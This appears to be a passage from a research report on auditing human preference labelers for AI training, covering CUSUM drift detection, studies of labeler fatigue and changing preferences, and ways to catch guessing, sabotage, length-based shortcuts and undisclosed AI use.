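CUSUM helps most when a labeler suddenly starts guessing, because the auditor doesn't have to wait until Friday to find out. It also catches someone who scores exactly 16 every week. If the misses are evenly spaced, S reaches the threshold in the fourth week, while the weekly rule is never triggered. But CUSUM detects a drop to 75% only about five gold items sooner than the weekly rule, which is little more than a day of Ana's work. A small campaign could reasonably prefer the weekly rule because it is easier to explain to labelers.

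Reynolds and Stoumbos (1999) found that this form of CUSUM detects changes substantially faster than a traditional chart of grouped results. In *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative*, the average wait for an alarm was 23.0 periods with a chart of grouped results and 6.7 with CUSUM. Ana's gain is smaller partly because the 16-out-of-20 rule is much stricter than a traditional chart.

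The auditor has to decide in advance what size of drop to look for. Bourazas (2026) explains in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* that a CUSUM designed for a particular shift detects it faster than any other chart with the same false alarm rate. A CUSUM designed for small shifts is slow to detect large ones, and vice versa.

The auditor also needs to know the labeler's normal accuracy. Someone who has always been right 85% of the time would set off an alarm every five or six weeks without having changed. New labelers therefore need a trial period to establish their usual accuracy, though if they are already careless then, the chart's baseline will include that carelessness.

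The calculations also assume that misses are independent, but they probably come in clusters, which cause extra false alarms. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024) examined two labelers who had each produced more than 50,000 labels and found that their accuracy on one set of tasks was moderately correlated with their accuracy on nearby sets.

CUSUM also works for anchors. Suppose a group normally prefers the human text in 70% of anchor comparisons, and the auditor wants to detect a fall to 60%. (Detecting a rise requires a second tally.) With a threshold of 5, CUSUM takes about 177 anchors to detect the fall and raises a false alarm about once every 6,600 anchors. If 100 labelers each judged two anchors a week, the auditor would notice the shift within a week. Detecting the same shift in Ana alone, at two anchors a week, would take more than a year and a half.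 Anchors are therefore suited to groups, while individual labelers need gold items, where scores can change much more.

### Models of changing accuracy

An auditor can use CUSUM to decide when to check a labeler, but not to estimate how accurate the labeler is now. Several research groups have tried to estimate this directly. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010) used a particle filter in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*. The software keeps many guesses about a labeler's current accuracy, moves each one slightly at every step, and gives more weight to those that best fit the latest answers. The researchers used the resulting estimates to choose whom to ask next. The method tracked accuracy well without gold answers and was better at finding the right labels than a majority vote of all the labelers.

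Jung and colleagues object that these results came entirely from simulations and that real labelers don't all change in the same way. They give the example of two people who each get five out of ten items right. Alice alternates between right and wrong, while Bob starts with four wrong answers and ends with four right ones. An average can't tell them apart, but Bob is clearly the better choice for the next item. Their model describes each labeler by a hidden level x:

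x(now) = c + φ·x(before) + noise

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here φ measures how strongly the last level carries over to the next, and c shifts the level up or down. Without noise, if Bob starts at x = −1 with c = 0.1 and φ = 0.9, his accuracy rises from 27% to 31% to 35% and eventually settles at 73%. For Alice, φ is negative, so her level swings back and forth.

They tested the model on 63 people who had judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. After ten answers from each person, it estimated the probability that the next would be right. For all but seven people, its estimates were better than using the person's share of right answers so far. But the model had data on whether every earlier answer was right. A preference campaign has this only for gold items, which make up 5% of Ana's work.

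The model may also fit drift poorly. When φ is between −1 and 1, a labeler's accuracy fluctuates around a fixed long-run level, which describes temporary fatigue better than a lasting change of standards. Donmez and colleagues' model sets c to 0 and φ to 1, so accuracy has no fixed level to return to. That assumption may be more useful to an auditor worried about permanent change.

Jung and Lease later studied how to use a limited number of gold items. With data from 49 people, they compared using all the gold at the start with saving everything after the first ten items for regular checks. With 15 gold items per person, they could predict whether the next answer would be right with 58.6% accuracy using regular checks and 56.1% without them. With 25 or more, the two schedules did about equally well. Regular checks helped most with people whose pattern of right and wrong answers kept changing,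 who are the people a drift audit is meant to find.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* uses a labeler's recent record to decide whether a person or an AI model should answer the next item. The researchers simulated people whose accuracy followed that of the three real picture labelers described earlier. For the labeler whose accuracy fell sharply, a system that accounted for changes over time was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for one that ignored them. The gains for the other two were about two percentage points and one percentage point.

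Most of the improvement came from learning each person's typical decline in advance. Withholding all feedback about the person's recent answers reduced the improvement by at most 0.4 points. Feedback helped somewhat more when accuracy dropped unexpectedly, which is the usual situation in an audit, but it still added no more than about 0.6 points.

The system can measure a person's accuracy only on items it sends them. If it stops sending them work, it can't detect that their accuracy has recovered, so the researchers suggest still sending an occasional item. Similarly, if a campaign suspends a labeler after an alarm, the auditor can't tell whether the problem was temporary or lasting without giving them new gold items.

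## Do labelers get worse over long campaigns?

Most labelers probably don't get much worse at simple factual tasks that they are free to stop. The largest study followed people for up to nine months and found almost no decline. Smaller studies show that some people get worse within a session, and that labelers' standards can change from one day to the next. There is much less evidence about people who compare AI responses all week.

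### Nine million labels about photographs

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analyzed 8.89 million labels from about 6,400 Mechanical Turk workers who had helped build Visual Genome, a large collection of labeled photographs. Some described parts of a picture, some wrote questions and answers about it, and others checked whether those questions and answers were right. The descriptions took nine months to collect, and the other two jobs took three months each.

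Hata and colleagues took the people who had completed at least 100 tasks and compared each person's accuracy at the start and end of their time on the job.

| Job | Labelers with at least 100 tasks | Median time worked | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures | 657 | 23 hours | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 15 hours | 88.4% | 87.5% |
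| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 9 hours | 88.1% | 89.0% |

(The times follow from the researchers' estimates of three minutes per checking task and four minutes for the others. Their own figure for checking is 6.0 hours, which doesn't fit that estimate.)

Individual labelers' accuracy changed by about three points on average, with some improving and others getting worse. Accuracy was measured as agreement with a majority of labelers, which alone could miss a shift in the whole group. But the researchers also had new labelers recheck 15,000 descriptions and answers six months later, and the majority verdicts matched the original ones 99.3% of the time.

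People also got faster at checking a question and answer, going from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4 seconds with no loss of accuracy. Their writing became slightly more repetitive. About 7% of those describing pictures and 2% of those writing questions used stock sentences that fit almost any picture. These sentences were still true, so the habit could not be detected by scoring accuracy, just as a labeler who guesses on close comparisons can't be detected with easy gold items.

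Early accuracy predicted later accuracy well. For people who wrote questions and answers for at least 200 tasks, accuracy on the first five tasks differed from accuracy on the last tenth of their work by an average of 3.4 points. Predicting the group's average for everyone gave an error of 6.9 points. Each task asked for 14 questions and answers, so the first five covered about 70. Hata and colleagues conclude that a company can cut back on gold items once it has found its good labelers.

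### Raising the pass mark

Accuracy might have stayed level only because people had worked out how much effort the job required. To test this, the researchers recruited another 1,134 labelers to judge whether descriptions fit pictures. Each task had 58 questions, including three gold items, about the same share as Ana gets. The software accepted or rejected a labeler's work based on the last 30 gold items. One group had a pass mark of 96%, which allowed one miss in 30, and the other had 70%. In each group, only some labelers could see their current rating and the pass mark.

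Labelers who could see that the pass mark was 70% averaged 93.6% accuracy, and those who could see a 96% mark averaged 95.2%. The pass mark had no significant effect on accuracy, but more people quit when they could see the higher one. Of the 267 people who could see the 96% mark, 200 stopped working once they fell below it, while almost everyone who could see the 70% mark kept going.

Hata and colleagues read this as weaker labelers removing themselves, but many of those who left probably had ordinary accuracy. A labeler who gets 94% of gold items right, the average in their pilot study, will have missed at least two of the last 30 more than half the time.

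The result counts against the theory that labelers reduce their effort until they only just pass. But the participants completed an average of about ten tasks each, or about 40 minutes of work, and a careless answer saved them only a few seconds, whereas Ana can save most of six minutes by not reading two long responses.

### From four-second checks to forty-hour weeks

The median labeler in the picture-description job worked a total of 23 hours. Ana reaches that total on the Wednesday of her first week. Only the busiest 1% came close to a professional's workload, working an estimated 45 eight-hour days each.

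These labelers also chose their own hours, and Hata and colleagues suggest that they took a break or quit when they felt tired. The study compares each person's late work with their own early work, so the averages can't look steady just because weak labelers left. But someone who quits as soon as they get bored never does the poor work that might have followed. Ana depends on her wages, so she is more likely to keep working when she is bored.

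Everyone in the study lived in the United States and had at least 95% of their past work on the site accepted, a rate that a rejection would have lowered. Nearly all the questions were factual. Labelers are unlikely to change their minds about facts, such as whether a zebra has stripes, but they can gradually come to prefer longer answers. A company that reduced its gold items because of this study would be assuming that full-time preference labelers behave like part-timers who can stop at any moment.

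### Changes within a session

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, 2,571 people each labeled 200 pictures, and 18 of them (0.7%) were more than ten percentage points less accurate on the second hundred than on the first. This gives a rough idea of how common sharp declines are. If everyone had been right 95% of the time, the group's average, luck alone would have produced about one such drop. Nine of the 18 passed the attention checks. Some of the other nine scored close to chance for most of the session, so they had probably never been trying.

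Smaller changes may be much more widespread. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) examined several hundred thousand scores that labelers gave web pages for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. These labelers resembled Ana more than the Mechanical Turk workers did. Microsoft paid them by the hour, trained and tested them, and regularly compared their scores with those of their peers and of specialist auditors.

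Scores rose by 1.09 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, for every hour a labeler worked without a long break. Successive scores also became more alike, and each took less time. Thomas and colleagues think that tired labelers found it easier to assume a page was adequate than to check it thoroughly, although the design of the scoring page may have made high scores easier to click. If the rise is steady, scores at the end of four hours without a long break would be more than four points higher than at the start. Versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most.

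Scores also varied with the time of day. They were almost two points above average at 2 p.m. and well below average between 2 and 6 a.m. The day of the week could make a difference of up to two points. A company that collected labels for its old model at night and for its new model after lunch could mistake the effect of the time of day for an improvement in the model.

Labelers' scores also depend on what they have just seen. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who began with 20 good documents scored the next 28 about 0.3 points lower, on a four-point scale, than people who had begun with 20 bad ones. In another experiment, people showed the opposite effect and tended to repeat a high first score. A labeler for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), who scored how subjective texts were, noticed a tendency to give lower scores after several highly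 subjective texts in a row. The paper cites similar order effects that Beck and colleagues reported in 2024 for labels of hate speech and offensive language.

Comparisons should remove part of this problem, because a labeler who grows more generous, like one who is strict, applies the same standard to both responses. But a labeler who has stopped checking facts will miss an error whether scoring one response or choosing between two.

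### Ten weeks of falling agreement

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* reports the clearest long-term decline. Three students labeled tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, and their agreement (κ) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, about ten weeks later.

The best predictor of agreement was the time between the three labels on a tweet. κ was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. In the last batch the average gap was over 20 days, probably because the students were fitting the work around their coursework and exams. Harder tweets don't seem to explain the drop in agreement, since agreement hardly varied with the length of a tweet. Speed doesn't seem to explain it either, since the students sped up most between the first and second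 batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had leveled off.

The researchers blame reduced engagement, and the long runs of identical labels described earlier support that explanation. Another possibility is that the students talked to each other. For 901 tweets, all three entered their labels within the same minute, which people working separately would rarely manage. They were told to work independently and couldn't see each other's labels, but they may have talked if they were sitting in the same room. If so, conversation inflated the early agreement, and the later figures reflect how much they had agreed independently all along. Gold items or repeats would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

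A labeler's standards can also change abruptly, with no sign of tiredness. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one of the two labelers marked 5.6% of one group of texts as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The labeler did the batches on different days, and the rate was flat within each. An audit that looked only for a gradual decline could miss a jump like this.

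### Strain that many labelers share

If strain pushes many labelers in the same direction, as in the earlier example based on Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis, collecting more labels won't remove the shift. If a fifth of the labels come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose response A, an even split becomes 53% to 47%.

A shift of three points looks harmless, but training can enlarge it. A 53% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, that gap multiplies the odds of the model producing A instead of B by

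e^(0.12/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With λ = 0.1, two responses that would otherwise be equally likely end up at odds of about 3.3 to 1.

A large workforce can also give false confidence. If N labelers work in groups of n, and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, they provide only as much information as

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

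independent people. For 1,000 labelers in groups of 200 with ρ = 0.1, that is about 48. The standard error of a preference share near 50% is then about seven points instead of 1.6. The correlation doesn't change the three-point shift, but makes it much harder to notice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values as illustrations, and point out that no one has directly measured ρ for preference labelers.

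Bing saw a shared shift among its labelers in April 2021. A daily quality score based on tens of thousands of labels, which normally varied by about 0.1 points, changed by almost 1.5 points practically overnight. Most of the change came from labelers in a few countries. Bing had not changed the labeling system or the workload, and the score returned to normal when it collected new labels. Thomas and colleagues suspect the cause was a major religious festival that began at the same time and may have left labelers tired or hungry, but they couldn't confirm this. The case shows that collecting many labels doesn't cancel out a shared shift, but it isn't evidence that months of stressful work cause one.

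The strain hypothesis is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about stress in preference labelers, and most of the evidence they cite comes from people who screen violent or abusive material. They propose that strain could affect preference data if the same people do both kinds of work, or if the prompts in a preference campaign concern abuse or self-harm.

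In either case, they predict that labelers who have seen more distressing content will increasingly prefer responses that validate the user unconditionally. Testing this prediction requires records that only the companies have. Labels that stay stable over time, after controlling for topic, model version and guideline changes, would count against the hypothesis.

### Preferences that were never stable

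A labeler who contradicts earlier answers may never have had a settled preference, though the inconsistency can look like fatigue. Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who had rated the same standard reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They draw on survey research going back to a 1964 study in which people gave almost random answers when asked the same political questions months apart.

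Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the person having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. One person, for example, gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time. The answer might have seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The researchers traced only four cases to failures in the rating process, such as careless reading.

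These categories depend heavily on the researchers' view of the content. The researchers assume that a routine greeting gives people no basis for a preference, so a distracted person who rates one at random falls into the first category. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items. This rules out gross neglect but not milder lapses, which easy checks miss.

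Preferences can change within a few days, even in people who haven't been through a long campaign. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one response "much better" preferred it again three days later in 73.9% of cases, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, the difference between the two rates could be chance, but neither rate was close to 100%.

An auditor therefore needs repeat items from the first weeks as well as the last. Unstable preferences should produce about the same inconsistency throughout, while fatigue should make it grow. Clear items are best for detecting that growth because guessing lowers self-agreement more on them. When a labeler starts guessing on a fifth of items, self-agreement falls by nine points on the clear repeats in the earlier example, but only from 70% to 66% on close calls where δ is 0.6.

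Auditors who mistake unstable preferences for fatigue and remove those labelers can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half had rated content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, so removing inconsistent raters made the data stricter.

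### Evidence from preference choices

The nearest older research comes from transport surveys, in which people choose repeatedly between options such as two routes. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, tested whether such choices become noisier as a survey goes on. Their model works like the reward-model formula with an extra factor, α:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(V(A) − V(B)))

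V is the value of an option, and a fall in α means that people choose less consistently. If two options differ in value by two, people choose the better one 88% of the time when α is 1 and 73% of the time when α is 0.5. A reward model trained on the choices made at α = 0.5 would learn a gap of one, so it would underestimate the difference in quality between the responses.

Hess and colleagues found no general decline in α in any of their datasets, but they found changes in how much weight people gave to different features, which could mean that people were discovering what they wanted. Earlier, a well-known 1994 study had found that choices became noisier over a survey of up to 16 questions, and an experiment with 96 choices had found that they became more consistent at first and then less so. But 96 choices are little more than a day's work for Ana, and the surveys Hess and colleagues analyzed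 had at most 16.

Recent studies of text comparisons and similar choices are just as short, and some measured speed instead of quality. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people chose between 15 pairs of posts in a content moderation task. They took an average of 31.7 seconds on the first pair and 13.2 on the last, and the researchers attribute the speedup to learning. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), labelers compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each and kept a steady pace. The slowest needed around seven minutes per pair, or seven hours in all. A steady pace makes rushing unlikely, but labelers can lose concentration without speeding up.

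*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell over long sessions of preference labeling, but fell less with a new format for recording side-by-side preferences than with a simple choice between two responses. Only five people used each format, so the gap may reflect differences between the people rather than the formats.

The best evidence from a long preference campaign is the steady share of anchor choices in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project. It suggests that the group's overall standards didn't change much, but it provides little information about individual labelers. Predictions that a labeler will judge as well in the sixth month as in the first are therefore based on evidence from easier work, while predictions that a labeler will wear out are based on single sessions and on tasks such as scoring web pages. Lambert lists the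 effect of repetitive labeling on people's preferences as an open question. Companies that have kept dated gold scores for their labelers may already have much of the data needed to answer it.

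## Can audits catch labelers who guess, follow a simple rule or ask an AI?

Gold items quickly catch a labeler who guesses on everything or deliberately picks the worse response. They catch a labeler who follows a rule such as "pick the longer response" only if the rule gives wrong answers on many gold items. They are a poor way to catch someone who asks an AI, because an AI will probably get most of them right. Response times and other records of behavior help somewhat, but they miss many people who use AI and flag some who don't.

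The table shows how five kinds of labeler should score on the clear gold items and repeat items from the earlier examples. A careful labeler matches the key on 97% of the gold items and their own first answer on 95% of the repeats.

| Labeler | Gold items, longer response right in half | Gold items, longer response right in 80% | Repeat items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully | 97% | 97% | 95% |
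| Guesses on everything | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the worse response | 3% | 3% | 95% |
| Always picks the longer response | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Copies an AI's choices | Probably over 90% | Probably over 90% | High if the AI is consistent |

### Guessing and sabotage

A labeler who guesses on every item has a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 of Ana's 20 gold items right. Repeat items also expose labelers who guess.

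Some labelers give wrong answers on purpose. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random, without paying any attention, or deliberately picked the worst response to sabotage the training. If a labeler reverses a share w of their answers and judges the rest carefully, their expected agreement with the answer key is

½ + (1 − 2w)(p − ½)

This is the care-rate formula with 1 − 2w in place of η, so reversing a fifth of the answers lowers the score as much as guessing on two fifths. On clear gold items, reversing a fifth lowers the score from 97% to 78%, while guessing on a fifth would lower it only to about 88%.

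Repeat items don't catch a labeler who always picks the worse response, but they can expose occasional sabotage. If a labeler reverses a random fifth of their answers each time, only about 66% of their repeats will match.

Guessing rarely produces a gold score far below 50%, since a guesser is as unlikely to get four or fewer items right out of 20 as to get 16 or more. A score that low could mean sabotage, but a labeler who has confused the two ends of the preference scale will get the same score, so the auditor should ask about that first.

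### Rules that fit the answer key

Suppose a labeler always picks the longer response. If the longer response is the gold answer in 16 of 20 items, this labeler scores 80% and passes Ana's test every week without reading the responses. The labeler would score 50% and always fail if the longer response were the gold answer in only 10 of the 20.

Partial use of the rule is harder to see. A labeler who judges half the items carefully and picks the longer response on the rest scores 88.5% on the lopsided gold items and 73.5% on balanced ones. Scoring the balanced items separately by whether the longer or shorter response is correct makes the rule obvious, because this labeler gets 98.5% right when the longer one is correct and 48.5% when the shorter one is. A careful labeler gets about 97% in both cases. Once gold items are balanced for length, auditors should compare these two scores instead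 of looking only at the total.

Checking agreement on the shared pool can also miss a labeler who follows a simple rule. If careful labelers choose the longer response in 70% of the shared pairs, someone who always chooses the longer response will agree with them 70% of the time. That is close to the 73% rate at which OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other in 2020.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe a correction called correlated agreement in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. It subtracts a labeler's agreement with other labelers on different questions from their agreement on the same question, so always giving the most common answer scores zero.

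To apply this to length, an auditor can record each choice as "longer" or "shorter". The rule-follower agrees with a careful colleague 70% of the time on the same pair and 70% of the time on different pairs, so the difference, which is the score, is zero. Two careful labelers who agree 73% of the time on the same pair would agree only 58% of the time on different pairs, for a score of 15 points.

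### Why an AI can pass gold items

Liu and colleagues' paper on golden questions chooses gold items automatically by selecting pairs on which a reward model is almost certain. Other AI models will probably get those pairs right too, so a labeler who copies an AI's choices should pass, and a good score doesn't show that a person judged the pairs. Gold items written by people have the same weakness if the better response is obvious to an AI.

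This is an inference, since Liu and colleagues did not test labelers who asked an AI. The closest evidence, from online surveys, is mixed. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records to identify people who had apparently not written their own answers. These people outperformed the other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but their answers to related questions were less consistent.

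Xu and Malkin (2026) found the opposite in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. Only 67.4% of suspected AI users passed a reading comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of other participants, although ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. The recruitment site may also explain the gap, because the reported rates imply that 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 participants came from Prolific.

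Gold items should catch a labeler who guesses at the choices and has an AI write the reasons. To catch a labeler who lets the AI choose, a campaign needs gold items that careful people get right and current models get wrong. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, expect such items to lose their value as models improve.

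### Comparing labelers with a model's answers

Zhang and colleagues developed a different test for AI use, which needs no answer key. The company has a model judge the comparisons, groups them by the model's answer, and calculates correlated agreement within each group.

The test measures agreement between labelers that the model's choices can't explain. The score is their agreement rate on the same comparisons minus their agreement rate on different ones. Suppose the model chose response A in 100 comparisons, and careful labelers choose A in 80 of them. A labeler who copies the model always chooses A, so they agree with a careful labeler 80% of the time whether the two judge the same comparison or different ones, and the score is zero. Two careful labelers tend to reject A on the same comparisons, so they might agree on 76% of the same comparisons and 68% of different ones, for a score of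 eight points.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 10,461 comparisons of AI responses, each judged by two ordinary labelers and two experts. They replaced some real labelers with simulated ones. Up to a fifth copied GPT-4, and others answered at random or gave the most common answer 90% of the time. The researchers then calculated how likely a real labeler was to score higher than a simulated one, with 0.5 being no better than chance.

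| Method | Average over all trials | Level reached in 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Correlated agreement, grouped by the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Plain agreement did worse than chance in some trials, ranking the simulated cheats above the real labelers. Grouping by the model's answer helped a lot, but 0.85 is still too low to justify dismissing anyone. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches 80% of the cheats will also flag 27% of the honest labelers. In a group of 100 with ten cheats, it would flag eight cheats and 24 honest labelers.

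The test also had advantages that a campaign would lack. The company and the simulated labelers both used GPT-4. When the company doesn't know which AI people are using, Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each labeler against several models and taking the lowest result. The simulated AI users also copied every answer, whereas real ones may ask only about difficult comparisons. But some of the "honest" labelers may have used AI too, which would make the method look worse than it is. The method needs several people's answers to each comparison, so most campaigns could apply it only to their shared pool. A labeler in that pool who honestly shares the model's preferences could be mistaken for a copier.

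### How many people use AI for paid online work?

Most measured rates of AI use come from surveys and writing tasks, not from preference campaigns. In an early study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used AI to summarize text when nobody had told them not to. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

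In newer studies, the estimated rate of AI use depends heavily on where researchers recruit. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on two sites and suspected AI use in 8% of Prolific participants and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk. They found no suspected cases among 50 Prolific participants whom they asked not to use AI. The keystroke study, with 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025, put the rate at about 9% despite measures to deter AI use.

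More people admit to AI use when the question covers all their past surveys. Nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used AI in some of their survey work, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. This is consistent with a rate of 8 or 9% in a single survey, since the larger figure would include someone who used AI once last year.

Handing a whole survey to an AI agent seems to be much rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific that checked about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and found that fewer than 1% were likely to be non-human. The rate was about 16% on Mechanical Turk, but the researchers think old-fashioned scripts produced those responses. When the researchers ran chatbots on the survey, the chatbots gave far better answers.

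Preference labelers could use AI either more or less than these groups. They work longer hours and can lose a steady income if they are caught, but they face many more repetitive tasks. Most of their answers are clicks, so checks for pasted text apply only to their written reasons.

### The 2026 dismissals

Cox obtained internal documents about contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's responses and do other work for OpenAI. Some projects include more than ten thousand people. The documents forbid the contractors to use AI for the work, and other contractors review what they submit.

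These reviewers must rely on their own judgment because their instructions ban AI detectors such as GPTZero as unreliable. The instructions also forbid them to use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, and must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". When unsure, many post examples in a group chat and ask colleagues whether they look AI-generated.

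Cox interviewed three contractors on these projects, and two said that people had lost the work for using AI. One said it happened "all the time". Another admitted using AI and showed what they described as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that hires some of the contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

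Human reviewers catch some AI use, but nobody has published how much they miss or how many honest people they accuse. Xu and Malkin's study gives a rough idea of how reliable such judgments are. Two researchers rated how likely each participant was to have used AI, and their ratings agreed fairly well. Of the people they suspected, 80% had also admitted using AI or had a suspicious record of copying and pasting. Neither the ratings nor this other evidence proves AI use, and each flagged people whom the other cleared.

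### Response times

A labeler who chooses faster than anyone could read the responses has not read them. The two responses about gold and silver necklaces contain 409 words, which take more than a minute and a half to read at 250 words a minute, so a choice after five seconds is strong evidence of guessing.

A choice after 40 seconds is much weaker evidence. Suppose a nurse is comparing two medical answers and sees a dangerous dose in the first line of one. Her expertise lets her choose the other at once, but a one-minute minimum would flag her. Practice also makes people faster. In the study by Hata and colleagues, photograph labelers sped up with practice and stayed just as accurate. A minimum time that suits beginners could therefore eventually flag the average labeler.

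Speed is an even poorer sign of AI use, though researchers often cite it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI use, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast work as a sign. But the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took a median of 606 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant and may again reflect the recruitment site. Still, a minimum time would probably have missed most of the suspected AI users.

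Velutharambath and colleagues also found that 17 of the 44 researchers had rejected work and 17 had blocked workers. They warn against penalizing people based on unreliable signals.

### Clicks, pasted text and bot checks

Other behavioral records have similar problems. Xu and Malkin tested a rule that flagged people as AI users if they often switched to another browser tab. It agreed with their main method for 79.9% of participants, only slightly more than the 76.9% for a rule that flagged nobody. The published figures imply that it found 24 of the 46 suspected AI users and wrongly flagged 18 other people. Counting mouse clicks did not help, since suspected AI users and other participants both averaged about 70.

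Copying and pasting is a more informative sign of AI use, but one instance isn't enough to flag someone, since almost a third of the participants had copied or pasted something at least once. Xu and Malkin flagged only those who had both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who had pasted something for every written answer. When they disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, AI use appeared to fall, but 29.4% of the responses were low-quality, such as "yes" to an open question. Discouraging AI can evidently leave a campaign with careless answers instead, so the campaign still needs gold items.

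Tools that look for automated responses often give different results. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* reports on a study that hid an instruction that software could read but people could not see. Sixteen participants followed the instruction, but only two of them had a low score from reCAPTCHA, which estimates whether a visitor is human. Rilla and colleagues also found identical nonsensical answers from a few participants whom no check had flagged. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Prolific's own check found no bots among about 1,800 American participants, while reCAPTCHA flagged 15.

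Prolific's check has the best published results. According to Retraction Watch, it identified all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and cleared all 124 that people had completed. But with only 124 people in the test, the true rate of false flags could be as high as 3%, or 30 people in a workforce of 1,000. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to join the study, pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outside researchers test the tool.

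When few labelers cheat, even a check that rarely flags honest people can flag more of them than cheaters. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. At those rates, if ten of 1,000 labelers handed their work to an agent, the check would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag about 20 of the other 990.

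A campaign can avoid many of these mistakes by using automatic signals only to decide whose work a person should review. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), an AI judge scored every written explanation, and the researchers personally reviewed labelers with many poor ones before removing anyone. They used response times only to remove clearly rushed work. After labelers submitted their own choice and reasons, they saw an AI's comparison of the two responses and could revise their answers. This let labelers correct oversights, and the researchers still had each labeler's initial judgment.

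## What should happen to a labeler who fails, and to their past labels?

A labeler who fails an audit should usually get feedback and another test before losing any assignments, because a first failure may come from bad luck or a misread rule. Keeping the labeler and keeping their past labels are separate decisions, so a campaign can reasonably dismiss someone and still train on all their past labels.

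### Matching the response to the cause

In *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018) separate measuring quality from acting to improve it, and treat selecting good workers and training workers as different strategies. An audit score only measures quality, so it can show that a labeler missed five gold items but not why. The right response, such as removing or retraining the labeler, depends on the cause.

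| Response | Cause it assumes | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the missed item | The labeler overlooked something or didn't know a rule | Openly marked gold slightly improved face labeling |
| Retraining | The labeler misunderstood the guidelines | Agreement rose in *HelpSteer2* and OpenAI's 2020 project, but much else changed too |
| Fewer or easier tasks | The labeler is tired or out of their depth | Indirect: Bing's labelers grew more generous the longer they worked without a break |
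| Lower weight in training | The labeler makes random errors | Helps most when many labelers are poor |
| Loss of a bonus | The labeler could do better but isn't trying | Mostly theory |
| Removal | The labeler can't or won't improve | In one dataset that Bragg and colleagues replayed, answers were more accurate with adaptive testing and removal than with no testing |

The easiest way to find the cause is to read the missed items. If Ana's five misses all involve the same rule, she needs to learn that rule, and taking away her bonus won't teach it to her. If they all fall late in the afternoon, she may need a break. If they have nothing in common, the auditor needs results from more gold items before acting.

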